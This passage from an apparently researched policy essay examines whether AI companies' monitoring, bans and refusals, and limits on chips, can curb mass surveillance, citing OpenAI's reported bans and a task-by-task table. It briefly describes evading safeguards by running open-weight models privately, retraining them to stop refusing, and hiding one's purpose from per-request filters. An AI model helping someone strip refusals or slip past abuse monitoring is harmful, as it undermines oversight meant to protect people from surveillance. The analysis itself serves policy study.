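Checking each request on its own also produces too many false alarms. Suppose a company receives a billion requests a day, of which 10,000 are for secret profiling. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 9,000 requests correctly and about a million wrongly. Monitoring whole accounts works better against mass profiling, because an account that ranks possible identities thousands of times a day is unusual even if no single request is. A stalker looking for one person makes too few requests to stand out.

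OpenAI has published some cases of surveillance work it detected. In February 2025, it said it had banned accounts, apparently from China, that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a tool to monitor protests in Western countries through social media. The tool seemed to run on another company's model. In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning a user who wanted help with a proposal to track Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. That plan depended much more on joining the records than on ChatGPT.

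These bans show that companies can catch users who describe what they are building. They are weak evidence about users who hide their purpose, since a company can't count the cases it misses. The builders of the protest tool may also have lost little more than a writing and coding assistant when they lost access to ChatGPT.

Anyone can avoid a company's monitoring entirely by downloading an open-weight model and running it privately. The developer can't see the requests or block the user, and a skilled user can retrain the model to stop refusing. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. This lag hardly matters for matching names, which small models already do well. It matters more for a web-searching agent, which benefits from stronger reasoning, and perhaps most for recognizing a writer from one comment.

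### What cost and delay can still achieve

A common argument for restrictions is that they can be useful even if a determined agency can eventually get around them. If refusals and failed attempts raise the cost of a profile from $4 to $20, an agency with $1 million can profile 50,000 people instead of 250,000. Bankston and Soltani argued that GPS tracking weakened a practical limit on surveillance by lowering its cost. Raising the cost has the opposite effect, because the agency must choose its targets more carefully.

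A few months' delay can also matter. The IRS sent addresses to ICE six weeks after receiving the June 2025 list, and a judge stopped the sharing about three months later. If ICE had needed six more months to get a working model, the court might have acted first. A delay would matter less where nobody is using the time to bring a lawsuit or write a law, as in a country whose courts don't restrain the police.

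Company restrictions also mean that more people must agree to a project. An engineer at an AI company can object to a request, refuse to remove a filter or warn the public. But extra approvals protect people only if officials can't replace whoever objects. Treasury officials got around the IRS's acting chief counsel in a day, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic just as quickly. If every leading company refused the same use, an agency would have to settle for an open-weight model. OpenAI says several other leading labs generally share its opposition to mass domestic surveillance, but each company can change its policy or interpret it differently in a contract.

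The value of either measure therefore depends heavily on the task.

| Surveillance task | Limits on chips or training | Company bans and refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Matching tax, benefits or voter records | No real effect | No real effect |
| Searching a face database | No real effect | Little effect, since police buy specialized software |
| Reading a population's messages | Would slow large models, but not small ones | Would delay it until an open model is good enough |
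| Analyzing video from a million cameras | Could slow it substantially | Would raise its cost and delay it |
| Identifying people with web-searching agents | Would slow searches for millions, but not thousands | Would slow mass use more than single searches |
| Recognizing a writer from one comment | Could delay better models, but not remove existing ones | Could block it on the strongest closed models |

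The first two rows include most of the government systems whose workings are public. Chatbot companies' policies don't bind NEC, whose software matches faces for Mobile Fortify, or an IRS programmer using a script. If Palantir added a commercial language model to ELITE, the model's developer could forbid that use, but officers would still have the combined address data, the map and the list of targets.
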